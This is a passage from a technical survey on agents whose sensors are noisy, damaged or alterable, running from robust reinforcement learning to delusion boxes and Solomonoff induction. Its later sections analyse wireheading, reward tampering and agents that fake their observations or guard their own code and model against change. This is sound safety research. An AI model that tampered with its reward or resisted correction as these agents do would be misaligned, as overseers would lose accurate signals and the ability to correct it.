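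The method was tested on simulated walking robots, with either the position or the velocity readings hidden and zero-mean Gaussian noise added to the remaining readings and the rewards. Across six tasks, it earned at least 14.18% more reward than SAC, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. It beat a method that only removes noise by at least 29.42%, and one that only groups equivalent observations by at least 136.63%. Each training update took about 200 milliseconds, compared with about 25 for SAC.

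Li and colleagues write that CaDiff can maintain stable performance under heavy noise, but their results support this for the four-legged robot and not for the one-legged hopper or two-legged walker. When the noise scale rose from 0.1 to 0.5, the four-legged robot's best return with position readings went from 791 to 789, while the hopper's fell from 214 to 24 and the walker's from 285 to 34. Raising the scale to 1 made little further difference to the hopper and walker, probably because they had already lost most of their performance.

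The designer must also choose $\delta$, which plays a similar role to the noise variance in a Kalman filter. The best value was 1 at the lowest noise level and 2 at the middle one. Every experiment used zero-mean Gaussian noise, so the results don't show how CaDiff would handle an offset or a dead channel.

### Updating the weights after deployment

When a policy's inputs change in a way that training did not cover, its weights may have to change too. Updating them requires some signal of what is wrong. During training, that signal is a reward or a correct label, but a deployed robot often has neither.

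A world model has a free substitute, because it predicts the next observation and soon finds out what that observation was. Kauvar, Doyle and colleagues (2023), in *Curious Replay for Model-based Adaptation*, make better use of this signal. They started with Dreamer, an agent that stores its experiences, trains a world model on random samples of them, and trains its policy on sequences that the world model imagines. If the environment changes after a million steps, nearly all the samples describe the old environment for a long time afterwards. Curious Replay instead chooses experience $i$ with a probability proportional to

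$$p_i = c\,\beta^{v_i} + (|L_i| + \epsilon)^{\alpha}$$

where $v_i$ is the number of times the model has already trained on the experience and $L_i$ is the model's error on it. The other symbols are constants. With their values of $c = 10{,}000$ and $\beta = 0.7$, the first term drops to about 280 when $v_i$ reaches 10 and to 8 when it reaches 20. The model therefore concentrates on new experiences first, and then on the ones it still predicts badly.

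In one test, an agent explored an empty arena for 500,000 steps before a ball appeared. With Curious Replay, the agent began interacting with the ball within 50,000 steps, more than six times sooner than without the method. On Crafter, a survival game in which each discovery opens up new tasks, Curious Replay raised the average score from 14.5 to 19.4.

Kauvar and colleagues tested agents on a walking task in which the background image changes after a million steps and changes back after two million. The agent with Curious Replay adapted better than the ordinary agent to the new background and did no worse when the old one returned. This is their closest test to a changed sensor, but the scene changed rather than the camera, and the agent kept receiving rewards throughout.

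Prediction error can also be a misleading guide to sensor faults. A dead channel that sends only zeros is easy to predict, so the model's error on that channel would soon fall to almost nothing, even though the policy would still lack the information the channel used to provide. A large error, like a large innovation in a Kalman filter, doesn't show whether the sensor or the world has changed.

Other training signals that need no labels also have problems. Engineers can train an encoder to predict which action the agent took between two observations, since the agent's actions are recorded. This helps only with features that those actions affect. Engineers can also train a network to give more confident outputs on the new data, but it may become more confident in wrong answers, like the active inference agent that counted its own guesses as evidence.

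*Homeward* (2026) describes an earlier method, FTM, for robot arms whose cameras have moved. FTM adapts the visual encoder using a demonstration recorded from the new viewpoint, so the signal for adaptation comes from a person, who must first notice that the camera has moved.

*AnyCamVLA* (2026) does not change the policy's weights. A separate network redraws each image as it would have looked from the original viewpoint and gives the result to the policy. This requires no new robot demonstrations, although the redrawing network is trained on pictures of scenes taken from several angles. *Homeward* also redraws the images, but it calculates the arm's position from the joint angles and pastes a rendered arm into the reconstructed scene. It requires a one-time calibration of the original camera.

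The patch for Ingenuity's failed inclinometer worked the same way, by restoring the inputs the rest of the system expected. Such a repair works only for the fault its designers had in mind. Redrawing an image from another angle, for example, would not correct the delay if a camera had started sending its images late.

### Damaged images in a world-model planner

Late pictures are among the faults in a recent study of how sensor damage spreads through a planner. Lee and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Task Success*, used DINO-WM, a world model with a fixed image encoder, on a simulated task in which a robot has to move a drawer. They damaged the planner's recent images in ten ways, five affecting their appearance and five their timing. They ran the same 50 tasks with clean and damaged images, and measured the effect at four stages:

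- how far the damage shifted the encoder's representation, in multiples of the shift that one normal step causes;
- how much of that difference remained when the model predicted the future with the same actions;
- how the planner now ranked the plan that had been the best of 300 candidates with clean images;
- whether the robot succeeded.

A large initial shift in the representation often faded. Overexposed images shifted it by 2.2 normal steps, but only 8% of the difference remained in the predictions, and the best clean plan usually still ranked first. Replacing the latest image with the one before it shifted the representation by only 0.8 steps, but 57% of the difference remained, and the best clean plan typically fell to 19th place. When Lee and Zhang replaced an older image in the planner's short history instead, the initial shift was almost identical, but only 4% of the difference remained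 and the best clean plan usually stayed first. An outdated latest image therefore appears to affect this planner much more than an equally large error elsewhere in its history.

Success rates followed a different order. The robot succeeded in 60% of tasks with clean images and 50% with overexposed ones, a difference of only five tasks. With a delay of ten steps it succeeded in 66%, although the delay had pushed the plan ranked first with clean images down to about 90th place. The 95% confidence interval for every comparison with clean images included zero, so the results don't establish that the delay helped or that overexposure hurt. A planner can also succeed with a plan it wouldn't have chosen with clean images, and it can correct itself when it replans.

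The results for individual tasks are slightly clearer. Lee and Zhang looked at the 30 tasks that the robot had solved with clean images. Damage to the images' appearance made the robot fail in 32 of 150 trials, and damage to their timing made it fail in 4 of 150. But each set of 150 trials uses the same 30 tasks five times, so it provides less evidence than 150 different tasks would.

The results also depend on the world model. In a second task, moving a cube, DINO-WM in low light still solved 8 of the 17 cases it had solved with clean images. Another world model, LeWM, solved only 2 of the 15 it had solved with clean images.

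Neither model adapts to the damage, so these figures measure tolerance. Lee and Zhang also restored only the latest image after a delay, and the planner's decision moved closer to the clean one in 7 of 10 cases. They didn't continue running the robot to see whether it would succeed.

### Using a classifier inside a belief update

A designer can also keep the neural network for interpreting images and leave the rest to an ordinary POMDP. Schäfers, Krale and colleagues (2026), in *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations*, give the example of a car that must read a traffic light with its camera and listen for an ambulance. Nobody could list the probability of every possible photograph of a red light, as the observation function requires. But an image classifier can estimate the reverse, the probability that the light is red given the photograph, and Bayes' rule connects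 the two:

$$O(z \mid s) = \frac{\Pr(s \mid z)\,\Pr(z)}{\Pr(s)}$$

In the belief update, $\Pr(z)$ is the same for every state and cancels. If all states are equally likely before any evidence, $\Pr(s)$ cancels too. Writing $f(s' \mid z)$ for the classifier's output, this leaves

$$b'(s') \propto f(s' \mid z)\,\sum_s T(s,a,s')\,b(s)$$

With a perfect classifier, this is exactly the standard update. The assumption about equal probabilities matters in practice because a classifier trained mostly on pictures of green lights may lean towards green, and the update would add that bias to every belief.

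Schäfers and colleagues also adjust the update for a classifier that may be wrong. They score its uncertainty about each image with a number $u$ from 0 to 1, for instance by running the network several times with random parts switched off and seeing how much its answers vary. One method ignores the image completely if $u$ is above a threshold, usually 0.1. The other mixes the classifier's output with a uniform distribution over the $n$ possible states,

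$$f_w(s \mid z) = \frac{u}{n} + (1-u)\,f(s \mid z)$$

and ignores the image only if $u$ is 0.5 or more.

Suppose the car's belief that the light is green is 0.2 before it receives an image, the classifier gives green a probability of 0.9, and $u$ is 0.4. Without adjustment, the belief rises to 0.69. With mixing, the classifier's 0.9 becomes 0.74 and the belief rises to 0.42. With the threshold, the belief stays at 0.2.

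In simulations with clean test images, the unadjusted update worked well. In a task where the agent identifies its location from photographs of flowers, an agent using this update scored 56.6, close to the 57.8 of an agent that was told the right answer. An agent that used only the classifier's latest output scored 45.1, and one trained end to end with deep reinforcement learning scored 34.5. The flower classifier made more mistakes than the classifiers in the other tasks, and an agent that remembers earlier evidence can recover from such mistakes. In the traffic-light task, where the classifier was more accurate, the belief brought no advantage. The agent scored −3.57 with it and −3.41 with the latest output alone.

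Schäfers and colleagues then corrupted some of the images, either by adding enough speckle to cut the classifier's accuracy to about 40% or by replacing them with pure noise. In the flower task and two navigation tasks on a frozen lake, the belief-based agents lost performance more slowly than the others. Until nearly every image was corrupted, they also did better than an agent that ignored images.

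The traffic light task was harder because the classifier often misclassified noisy images with high confidence, so the uncertainty score did not reveal these errors. In the flower task, adjusting for uncertainty lowered performance. Schäfers and colleagues suspect that an uncertain classifier could still narrow the choice to a few flowers, and that the adjustment discarded this information.

The classifier had not been trained on corrupted images. But Schäfers and colleagues also corrupted the images the planner used to prepare its policy, so the corruption was less new to the planner. The task would be harder for a car whose camera failed after planning had finished.

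An explicit belief allows one more check, which this method doesn't use. If traffic lights rarely change between frames but the classifier alternates between "red" and "green", its outputs will repeatedly differ from the belief's predictions. The agent could measure this disagreement, as a Kalman filter does with its innovations, and infer a problem with its camera or classifier even when every output has high confidence. If the classifier confidently labeled every noisy image "green", the check wouldn't detect the problem until the light was unlikely to have stayed green that long.

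## Agents whose sensors can be rewritten by the environment or by themselves

In the cases so far, sensors drifted, wore out or broke. But a sensor is also an object in the world, and people, other machines and the agent itself can alter it on purpose. The owner of a household robot may unscrew its camera. A robot that earns points for seeing a clean floor could tape a picture of a clean floor over its lens. To represent the missing camera, a model must allow sensors to be added and removed. The taped picture raises a new question, which is whether the agent has any reason to keep its sensors accurate.

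### Sensors that belong to the agent

Miles (2021), in *Markov Decision Processes with Embedded Agents*, proposes a model for agents that their surroundings can alter. It has eight parts:

$$M = \langle S, A, T, R, P, Se, Br, \gamma \rangle$$

$S$, $A$ and $\gamma$ are the states, actions and discount factor, as in a POMDP, except that the states leave out the agents. $P$ is a set of perceptions, $Se$ a set of possible sensors, and $Br$ a set of possible *brains*, meaning learning algorithms. An agent consists of one brain, some actions and some sensors:

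$$ag = \langle br, A_{ag}, Se_{ag} \rangle$$

Each sensor is a function that takes the state of the world, the agents and their rewards, and returns a perception. A brain takes the agent's latest reward, its perceptions and its available actions, and returns an action together with a new brain for the next step. $R$ gives every agent its reward. The transition function differs most from the standard one:

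$$T : S \times \langle Ag \rangle^{*} \times \langle A \rangle^{*} \to S \times \langle Ag \rangle^{*}$$

The star marks a list of any length. $T$ takes the current state, the agents and their actions, and returns a new state and a new list of agents. A single step can therefore move a coffee pot, remove a robot's camera, erase its memory or delete the robot.

In one of Miles's examples, a team of robots cleans a tinkerer's house while the tinkerer adds and removes the robots' parts at random. The vacuum cleaner has a distance sensor and the coffee maker has a temperature sensor. Every part carries a radio tag, and each robot starts with a sensor that reads the tags.

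Suppose the vacuum is 2 metres from a wall. Its sensors are $\{\text{distance}, \text{tags}\}$, so its brain receives the number 2.0 and a list of tags. It drives half a metre towards the wall, and the tinkerer pulls off the distance sensor. $T$ returns a world in which the vacuum is 1.5 metres from the wall, and an agent whose only sensor is $\{\text{tags}\}$. At the next step the brain receives a shorter list of tags and no distance. A brain that tracks its position could still predict 1.5 metres, with growing uncertainty, by running the belief update without an observation. A brain that only stores a value for each action under each perception would have no entry for this situation and have to start again.

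If the tinkerer then fits the coffee maker's temperature sensor to the vacuum, the brain starts to receive a new number, perhaps 21.5. $T$ has added a function to the agent, but the brain receives only the function's output and has to work out what it means, as the Bayes-adaptive agent did with an unknown ear. The tag may help if the brain remembers which robot used to carry that part. Miles suggests that a good algorithm would model which tasks need which parts, but does not simulate this example.

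### What the model adds and what it still fixes

State augmentation can describe the same events. The modeller adds the vacuum's set of sensors to the hidden state and gives each set its own observation function. Miles objects that losing a sensor then moves the agent to another "layer" of states, where every action works as before and only the observations differ, although the robot is in the same kitchen with one part missing. That is a fair complaint about clarity, but Miles's model doesn't make planning any easier. With ten positions and three removable sensors, the augmented POMDP and Miles's model both have 80 combinations of position and sensor set.

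The bigger difference is that Miles's model includes the agent's brain, the procedure that chooses its actions. A POMDP leaves this procedure out, so it can't represent an event that erases what the agent has learned. Miles's model can, because $T$ can replace a brain as easily as a camera. But the usual definition of a best policy no longer applies, because it assumes that the agent will keep following the policy, and $T$ may replace it halfway through.

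Miles acknowledges that some things remain fixed. The list of possible sensors doesn't change, the reward reaches each agent through a channel that nothing can alter, and each sensor is a single unit that is either present or absent. If a rock scratches a camera, the modeller has to include a range of cameras from perfect to ruined and let $T$ swap one for another. The brain then treats the scratched camera as a new sensor, which discards the useful fact that it still works almost as it did before. A Kalman filter with a drifting bias keeps that information because it starts each step from the previous estimate.

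In *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*, Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) call an agent *sensitive* to a state of the world if that state changes how its sensors, policy or actuators work. The definition also covers partial damage, and one of their examples is a simulated agent that must collect some resource to keep its eyesight sharp. They propose the idea as a framework and don't test it.

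### Trying a new sensor on a copy

An agent that encounters a modification must decide whether to accept it. Miles tested an algorithm called just-copy-it, which makes a restricted copy of the agent, applies the modification to the copy, and measures the copy's reward. If the copy earns more than the original did, the original accepts the modification too.

In the main test, an agent crosses a grid to reach a goal, and one square holds "whisky" that permanently makes 90% of the agent's moves exploratory. An ordinary learning agent had no way to avoid the whisky. The copying agent usually avoided it, although in one run its copy drank the whisky and happened to do well, so the original drank it too. The copying agent also had a large advantage in its extra sensors, which identified the squares that would modify it.

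The agent accepted a camera that let it see further, but consistently refused one that showed every square within a radius of several squares. The second camera produced so many different perceptions that the copy couldn't learn what to do with them before the trial ended. The agent might have accepted this camera after a longer trial, but it would have had to stand still for the extra time.

### The delusion box

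Miles's agents encounter modifications that somebody else has left lying around. Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, give the agent control of its own input. They split the environment into an *inner environment*, which is the world the designers care about, and a *delusion box*, which sits between that world and the agent. Each action has two parts:

$$a_t = \langle d_t, a^e_t \rangle$$

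The inner environment responds to $a^e_t$ and produces an observation $o^e_t$. The other part, $d_t$, is a program that the box runs on that observation, and the agent receives only the result, $o_t = d_t(o^e_t)$. At the start, the program returns the observation unchanged.

The agents in the paper resemble AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. Each weighs all the computable environments that fit its history and picks the action with the highest expected utility. They differ in how they assign utility to a history and how much weight they give each future step.

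**The reward-maximiser** receives a reward between 0 and 1 as part of each observation. It can program the box to replace the reward with 1 at every step. Write $P(DB)$ for the probability it gives to the existence of the box, and $r$ for the average reward it expects without using it. If it tries the box, it gets 1 whenever the box exists, so the value of trying is at least $P(DB)$. If it doesn't, it gets $r$ when the box exists and at most 1 when it doesn't. It will therefore use the box at the latest when

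$$P(DB) > P(DB)\,r + \big(1 - P(DB)\big)$$

Collecting the terms in $P(DB)$ gives $P(DB)(2 - r) > 1$, or

$$P(DB) > \frac{1}{2 - r}$$

An agent that expects 0.5 from honest work switches once it is 67% sure the box exists, and one that expects 0.9 switches at 91%. This bound is deliberately cautious because it assumes that trying a box that isn't there earns nothing, while abstaining would have earned the maximum. If abstaining earns $r$ whether or not the box exists, the agent switches as soon as $P(DB)$ exceeds $r$. If a failed attempt also earns $r$, the agent switches at any nonzero $P(DB)$.

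**The goal-seeker** gets a one-time utility of 1 when its observations show that it has reached its goal, and each step of delay halves that value. Suppose the shortest convincing sequence of fake observations takes $k$ steps and reaching the real goal takes $l$. Faking is worth at least $P(DB)\,2^{-k}$ and reaching the real goal is worth at most $2^{-l}$, so the agent uses the box if $P(DB) > 2^{k-l}$. If it can fake the sight of the goal in one step and would need five steps to walk there, it uses the box even when $P(DB)$ is just above 1/16.

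**The prediction-seeker** scores a point whenever it predicts its next observation correctly. It would make roughly $-\log_2 \rho(q)$ mistakes before learning its environment $q$, where $\rho(q)$ is that environment's prior probability. Suppose its actual environment has a prior of one in a billion, while all environments that contain a box have a combined prior of one in a thousand. The agent would make about 30 mistakes before learning the whole environment, but only about 10 before learning that it has a box. It can then make the box output the same observation forever and never make another mistake.

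**The knowledge-seeker** acts to get observations that rule out as many possible environments as it can. It can learn little from a box that runs its own program except that the box exists, and the box would hide the inner environment, which contains everything else it might learn. Ring and Orseau conclude that this agent might try the box but won't use it consistently.

The reward-maximiser needs the box to overwrite only its reward, so it can still observe the rest of the world accurately. The goal-seeker and the prediction-seeker need it to overwrite their observations, which leaves them unable to see the world.

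That difference matters once the environment can also rewrite the agent's program. In a special case, Ring and Orseau argue that the best reward-maximiser behaves exactly like an agent whose only goal is to keep its own code intact. Because the box already supplies full reward, the agent can lose reward only by becoming a different program. It therefore has a strong reason to watch for threats, and it keeps an accurate view of everything except its reward. The prediction-seeker faces a trade-off, because looking at the world might warn it of danger but may also lead it to make a wrong prediction.

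### How much the arguments establish

Ring and Orseau call their claims "statements", support them with "arguments", and say they give proofs only where possible. The algebra for the reward-maximiser is sound, but they assume that the agent has already explored enough to make $P(DB)$ as high as necessary. An agent receiving a reward of 0.9 would have to become 91% sure of a box it has had little reason to look for. They themselves argue that some agents stop exploring. For example, an agent that values its own survival might never repeat an action that once deleted its program for a single step, even if the action had since become harmless.

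Ring and Orseau's argument about the knowledge-seeker covers only a version of the agent that already knows its environment, though they expect the learning version to behave the same way. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) points out that the knowledge-seeker has a reason to prefer the world if the box's programs can't generate random observations. If the box had a source of true randomness, it could supply endless surprises, and an agent that scores itself by how improbable its history is might choose those over the world.

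The argument also assumes that the box is permanent, invisible to everyone else and carries no penalty. If running it reduces the reward by $c$ at each step, the same derivation gives a threshold of $1/(2 - r - c)$, which reaches 1 when $c = 1 - r$. A penalty of 0.1 is therefore enough to defeat the argument for an agent that can earn 0.9 without the box, but an agent that can earn only 0.5 would need a penalty of 0.5.

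*Wireheading* means manipulating the measurement of reward instead of earning it. The term comes from experiments in which rats stimulated electrodes in their own brains and neglected food. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (2025) notes that there is extensive theory about wireheading but still few demonstrations. In *Satisfied, Not Solving* (2026), agents trained with PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, could work on a task or relieve a simulated need directly. The total reward from relieving the need was capped, and solving the task was the best policy at every setting the researchers checked. In both tasks tested, the agents relieved the need, left the task unsolved, and did worse than agents without the need signal.

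Unlike Ring and Orseau's agents, which take the shortcut because it is optimal, these agents took it even though it wasn't, presumably because it was easier to find. They returned to the task when resetting the signal carried a modest penalty, which is consistent with the calculation above. The researchers registered their hypotheses in advance and report that nine failed, so the pattern is probably not simple.

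### What counts as rewriting a sensor?

An ordinary POMDP can describe a delusion box. *Avoiding Wireheading with Value Reinforcement Learning* (2016) includes any rewriting of the sensor in the state. The world produces a true reward $\check{r}$, the current state $s$ determines a function $d_s$, and the agent sees $r = d_s(\check{r})$. If the agent has jammed its reward sensor at 1, $d_s$ returns 1 whatever the true reward is. This is state augmentation again, with tampering as another hidden condition of the sensor.

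It is harder to say which changes should count as tampering. A robot changes what its camera shows every time it turns its head, and if it tapes a picture over the lens, the camera still accurately shows whatever is in front of it. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) therefore defines tampering in terms of the features of the world that matter for the task. The agent tampers if it pushes the relationship between those features and the observation outside the range its designers intended. This definition is workable, but it depends on the designers' intentions, which the POMDP does not include.

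The paper's example is a small grid with rocks and diamonds, where the agent sees only four squares at a time. Its reward counts the diamonds it appears to see in a goal area. The agent can stick a fake diamond on its view by visiting a special square, and it gets the highest observed reward by covering all four squares with fakes and then going to the goal area. If the agent also uses this view to steer, it has a reason to avoid adding fakes, because they hide the squares it needs to see. If the reward came from a separate camera, the agent could cover that camera's view and keep its own clear.

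A well-kept sensor is therefore poor evidence of what an agent is trying to achieve. Suppose a judge uses a camera to look behind the door the tiger agent chooses, and scores the agent on what the camera shows. An agent that cares only about its score might maintain its own hearing carefully and also tape a picture of the reward over the judge's lens.

### Utility over states

The standard POMDP assumes that the reward function, $R(s, a)$, depends on the state and the action but not on the observation. An agent that plans with this function therefore gains nothing by making the world look better than it is. The incentive to do so arises when the agent doesn't have $R$ and tries to maximise a sensor signal instead.

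*Agents Over Cartesian World Models*, by Xu and Hubinger, defines a *Cartesian world model* by removing the reward from a POMDP and adding the agent's internal states. The model has environmental states $E$, observations $O$, internal states $I$ and actions $A$, connected by three functions. *Observe* gives the probability of each observation in each environmental state, *orient* turns observations into internal states, and *execute* describes what actions do to the environment. The agent supplies a fourth function, *decide*, which chooses an action based on its internal state.

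An agent's utility can depend on environmental states, observations, internal states or actions. An agent with utility over observations would be content in a perfect virtual reality. One with utility over internal states might alter its own memory or mood directly, and one with utility over actions might only care about keeping a promise. An agent with utility over environmental states uses *observe* as a tool for choosing actions. Cleaning the lens or buying a periscope helps it choose better ones, but entering a virtual reality does not.

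It may not be possible to tell an agent's type from its behaviour. An agent that values observations but hasn't discovered that it can fake them will act just like one that values the state of the world. Tests done before that discovery therefore give little evidence of what the agent would do afterwards. Xu and Hubinger also show that, given reasonable assumptions, several types of utility function can describe the same behaviour, though some descriptions are much more contrived than others.

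An agent that learns its model of the world has no list of states at the start, which makes it hard for a designer to define utility over states. Hibbard (2011), in *Model-based Utility Functions*, proposes a two-step solution. The agent first learns a model from its actions and observations. It then matches a description from its designer, such as "John Smith is healthy", to something in that model and uses the match to compute its utility.

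One of Hibbard's examples has a true-or-false variable that takes a new random value every four steps and otherwise stays the same. The agent scores 1 if it guesses the next value correctly. It can also overwrite its own view of the variable. If it leaves its view alone, it is right on three of every four steps and has an even chance on the other, for an average of $(3 + 0.5)/4 = 0.875$. If it keeps overwriting its view, it can only guess at random, and its average falls to 0.5. An agent scored on matching what it *sees* would overwrite its view, because it could then make the view agree with its guess every time and score 1.

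The example gives the agent a reason to leave its view unaltered on only one step in four, right after the value may have changed. On the other three, overwriting its view neither helps nor hurts it. Hibbard makes a similar point about worlds without randomness, where an agent with an accurate model can predict everything and no longer needs its sensors. He also says that he has shown this by example and hasn't proved it for a broad class of agents.

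### What accurate hearing is worth

The tiger problem can be used to quantify the motive. If the agent has to open a door in every round, has an accuracy of 0.85 and waits for a lead of two observations, it gains about 4 points a round.

The agent can also be given a box that controls what it sees when a door opens. If its utility depends on what it sees, it programs the box to show the reward, opens a door without listening and counts 10 points. The tiger is behind that door half the time, so by the original scoring the agent loses 45 points on average. An agent whose utility depends on the actual state calculates the same −45 in advance, because its model includes the box and the false picture it would show.

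If the same agent's hearing accuracy fell to 0.6, it would lose between 21 and 22 points a round even with the best choice of lead. It should therefore give up as much as 25 points a round to keep its accuracy at 0.85. An agent that scores its own faked view would give up nothing, since it doesn't listen.

An agent that cares about the state should still give up accurate observations if the reward for doing so is large enough. If a box overwrote everything the agent heard, the agent would have to open a door without any useful observations, and it would score about 49 points less than usual. It should therefore accept the box if offered 50 points a round to do so.

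Christov-Moore and colleagues suggest a more general reason to protect sensors. An agent that has to survive in a dangerous world is better off with many options open, and damage to its sensors removes options and makes it worse at predicting which ones remain. This would apply to agents with many different goals, including one that has faked its own reward but watches the world closely, such as Ring and Orseau's reward-maximiser.

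### Where the motive fails

All these prices come from the agent's own model, so a mistaken model gives mistaken prices. Suppose someone sells the agent a hearing aid that it believes will raise its accuracy to 0.97, but the device reports "left" every time. With the same lead of two, the agent would expect to listen about twice, open a door worth 9.9 points and gain about 7.8 points overall. Its usual gain is 4, so it should be willing to pay up to 3.8 points a round for the device. It will then hear "left" twice in every round, open the right-hand door and lose 47 points on average, before counting the price. The agent has bought a delusion box even though it has no wish to deceive itself and cares only about where the tiger really is. An active inference agent may overvalue a mental action that sharpens its precision for the same reason.

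An agent can also fail because it can't tell which state is which. For example, if the Bayes-adaptive agent with prior counts of 1 and 1 doesn't learn from opening doors, it expects to lose 45 points however clean its ear is. It therefore calculates that cleaning is worthless and will let the ear decay. Hibbard's proposal has a related weakness. The designer's description may fit nothing in the learned model, or several things, which leaves the agent with no definite state to care about. Hibbard thinks designers will usually know enough about the physical world to avoid this.

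The agent may also alter its model instead of its sensor. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* examines agents whose reward depends on their beliefs. Suppose the tiger agent stores its belief as a pair of numbers, with "left" first, and its reward function reads them in that order. If further training reversed the order, the same reward function would reward the wrong door. An agent that foresees this has a reason to prevent any change to its model, including one that would correct an outdated estimate of its hearing. Designers could have the agent plan as though its present model will always choose its actions, which should remove its reason to protect the model.

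*Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (2026) describes the opposite danger, that a self-modifying agent will change its model too freely. It may come to treat every surprise as noise, so that new evidence no longer changes its beliefs. In a Kalman filter, this would mean raising the assumed variance of the sensor noise until the gain is close to zero, so that the filter ignores a sensor that works perfectly. Such an agent could still pass familiar tests, because they only require what it already believes. To detect the problem, a tester would have to change something in the world and see whether the agent notices.

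Memory is vulnerable in the same way. A belief summarises past observations, so anything that can edit the summary can do as much damage as a false sensor. In *Self-Modification and Mortality in Artificial Agents*, Orseau and Ring (2011) study agents whose memory is part of the environment. They find that guaranteeing such memories are trustworthy is difficult, even for an agent with infinite computing power.

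The Cartesian world model protects the agent's memory behind a boundary between agent and environment, but Xu and Hubinger acknowledge that no such boundary exists in nature. They are unsure what would happen to an agent that discovered this, although they point out that people learned they were made of atoms and kept acting. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (2025) formalizes an agent without this boundary. The agent is a small automaton running inside the environment, and its input, output and internal state are each a region of the environment's state. A process can rewrite the agent's sensor just by changing the contents of one of those regions.

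## A universal reasoner that must infer how its experiences connect to the world

Every agent so far has started out knowing something about its world and how its observations relate to it. The Bayes-adaptive agent did not know how accurate its hearing was, but it knew that there were two doors and that its reports were about them. A *universal reasoner* gets only a stream of data, from which it must infer both what kind of world it lives in and how that world produces the data. Theorists usually give such a reasoner unlimited computing power so that they can ask what it should infer before asking how much computation the inference would take.

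### Solomonoff induction and AIXI

*Solomonoff induction*, which Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, is a method for predicting the next symbol in any sequence. Its hypotheses are computer programs that print sequences. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, an essay by Abram Demski and Scott Garrabrant for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, explains the starting probabilities with coin flips. Suppose someone writes a program by flipping a coin for each bit and runs it on a universal computer, which can run any program. A particular program of $\ell$ bits comes up with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so shorter programs start with more weight. The probability of seeing a sequence that begins with $x$ is then

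$$M(x) = \sum_{p\,:\,\text{output of } p \text{ begins with } x} 2^{-\ell(p)}$$

and the probability that the next symbol is $b$ is $M(xb)/M(x)$. In effect, the reasoner throws out every program that has printed something wrong and weights the rest by length. No real computer can do the whole calculation, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell whether one of them will ever print another symbol.

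The method guarantees a limit on how much worse the reasoner's predictions can be than those of any program it considers. The loss on each prediction is $\log_2(1/p)$, where $p$ is the probability the reasoner gave to what then happened, so a fifty-fifty guess loses one bit. If a program $h$ has a prior probability of $2^{-20}$, the reasoner always gives the data at least $2^{-20}$ times the probability that $h$ gives it. Its total loss therefore never exceeds that of $h$ by more than 20 bits, however long the sequence runs.

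AIXI, which Marcus Hutter proposed in 2000, adds actions. Each program now reads the agent's actions and prints its observations and rewards, and AIXI takes the action with the highest expected total reward. *Bridge Collapse* (Bensinger, 2014) describes a miniature version in which an agent, Alice, exchanges single bits with an environment, Everett. Alice starts with four equally likely hypotheses: Everett always sends 0, always sends 1, sends back her last bit, or sends back its opposite. She sends 1 and receives 1, so Everett either always sends 1 or sends back her last bit, with a probability of 50% each. If she wants to receive 1s, she doesn't need to find out which is true, because always sending 1 works under both.

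A POMDP uses separate functions for the world and for sensing, but each of AIXI's hypotheses is a single program. One program might simulate a room, a camera and the light between them, and print the camera's pixels. Another might print the same pixels using a rule that doesn't model a room. Each program has a single length, and AIXI has no separate observation function that it could mark as uncertain or out of date.

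### Two explanations of a cyan patch

Rob Bensinger, working from notes by Eliezer Yudkowsky, made the missing division explicit in *Building Phenomenological Bridges*. His example is an artificial reasoner called Cai, which sees four patches of colour at a time. So far it has seen this:

| Moment | First patch | Second patch | Third patch | Fourth patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cyan | yellow | yellow | magenta |
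| 2 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |
| 3 | cyan | yellow | cyan | magenta |
| 4 | cyan | yellow | yellow | yellow |

Cai assumes that it is the black tile at the centre of a three-by-three grid, where every tile is black, white or grey and changes according to fixed local laws. It also assumes that the four patches show the tiles to its south, west, north and east. To predict the next colours, Cai needs a theory of how the tiles change (its physics) and a revisable *bridge hypothesis* about how its experiences correspond to those tiles.

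Hypothesis A has a simple bridge: black looks cyan, white looks yellow and grey looks magenta. The northern patch turned cyan at moment 3, so under this bridge the northern tile really did turn black and then white again. The physics has to explain that, and it needs four rules:

- neighbouring grey and white tiles swap shades;
- a white tile with white on one side and grey on the opposite side turns black instead;
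- a black tile between two white ones turns white;
- a black tile that also touches a third white tile stays black, which is what keeps Cai itself from changing.

Hypothesis B keeps only the first of these rules. Its bridge is the same as A's except that grey tiles to the north look cyan. Under B, a grey tile arrived to the north at moment 3 and looked cyan to Cai, and nothing turned black.

Both hypotheses fit all 16 patches, but they give different predictions for moment 5. Under A, moment 5 will look like moment 3, with a yellow patch for the west. Under B, the western patch will be magenta, because the north-west corner contains a second grey tile that doesn't exist in A's world.

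Before that observation arrives, Cai has to judge by simplicity, and the answer depends on how heavily it penalizes each kind of complexity. Suppose every extra rule adds 10 bits. A has three extra rules of physics and B has one extra bridge rule, so B is favored by 20 bits, or about a million to one. If each bridge rule adds 40 bits instead, A is favored by 10 bits, or about a thousand to one. *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, a sequel to the Cai example, lists this relative weighting among the awkward features of the approach, since a designer could easily get it wrong.

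If Cai barely penalizes complex bridges, it could conclude that the universe is a single apricot, with each atom linked by its own rule to some complicated experience. If it penalizes them too heavily, it will conclude that the world consists of objects shaped exactly like its experiences. Solomonoff induction does determine how to weigh the bridge's complexity against that of the physics, because both are parts of one program and every bit counts the same, but the weighting depends on the programming language.

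If a designer gave Cai A's bridge as a fixed assumption and Cai's northern sensor really did show grey as cyan, Cai would have to invent new physics to account for the faulty sensor. It would have to do so again after each new fault or repair. *Building Phenomenological Bridges* argues that designers shouldn't build in certainty about how a machine's perceptions arise from its parts, because they aren't certain themselves, and that this matters most if the hardware is likely to change. The hope is that ordinary updating would soon favour a better bridge over a wrong one.

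Cai could also have bridges to its own hardware. If it looked at its circuits through a microscope, it might find that a positive voltage in a certain transistor goes with experiencing a 1. A complete bridge would also specify which physical states go with having no experience.

### Can such a reasoner represent damage to itself?

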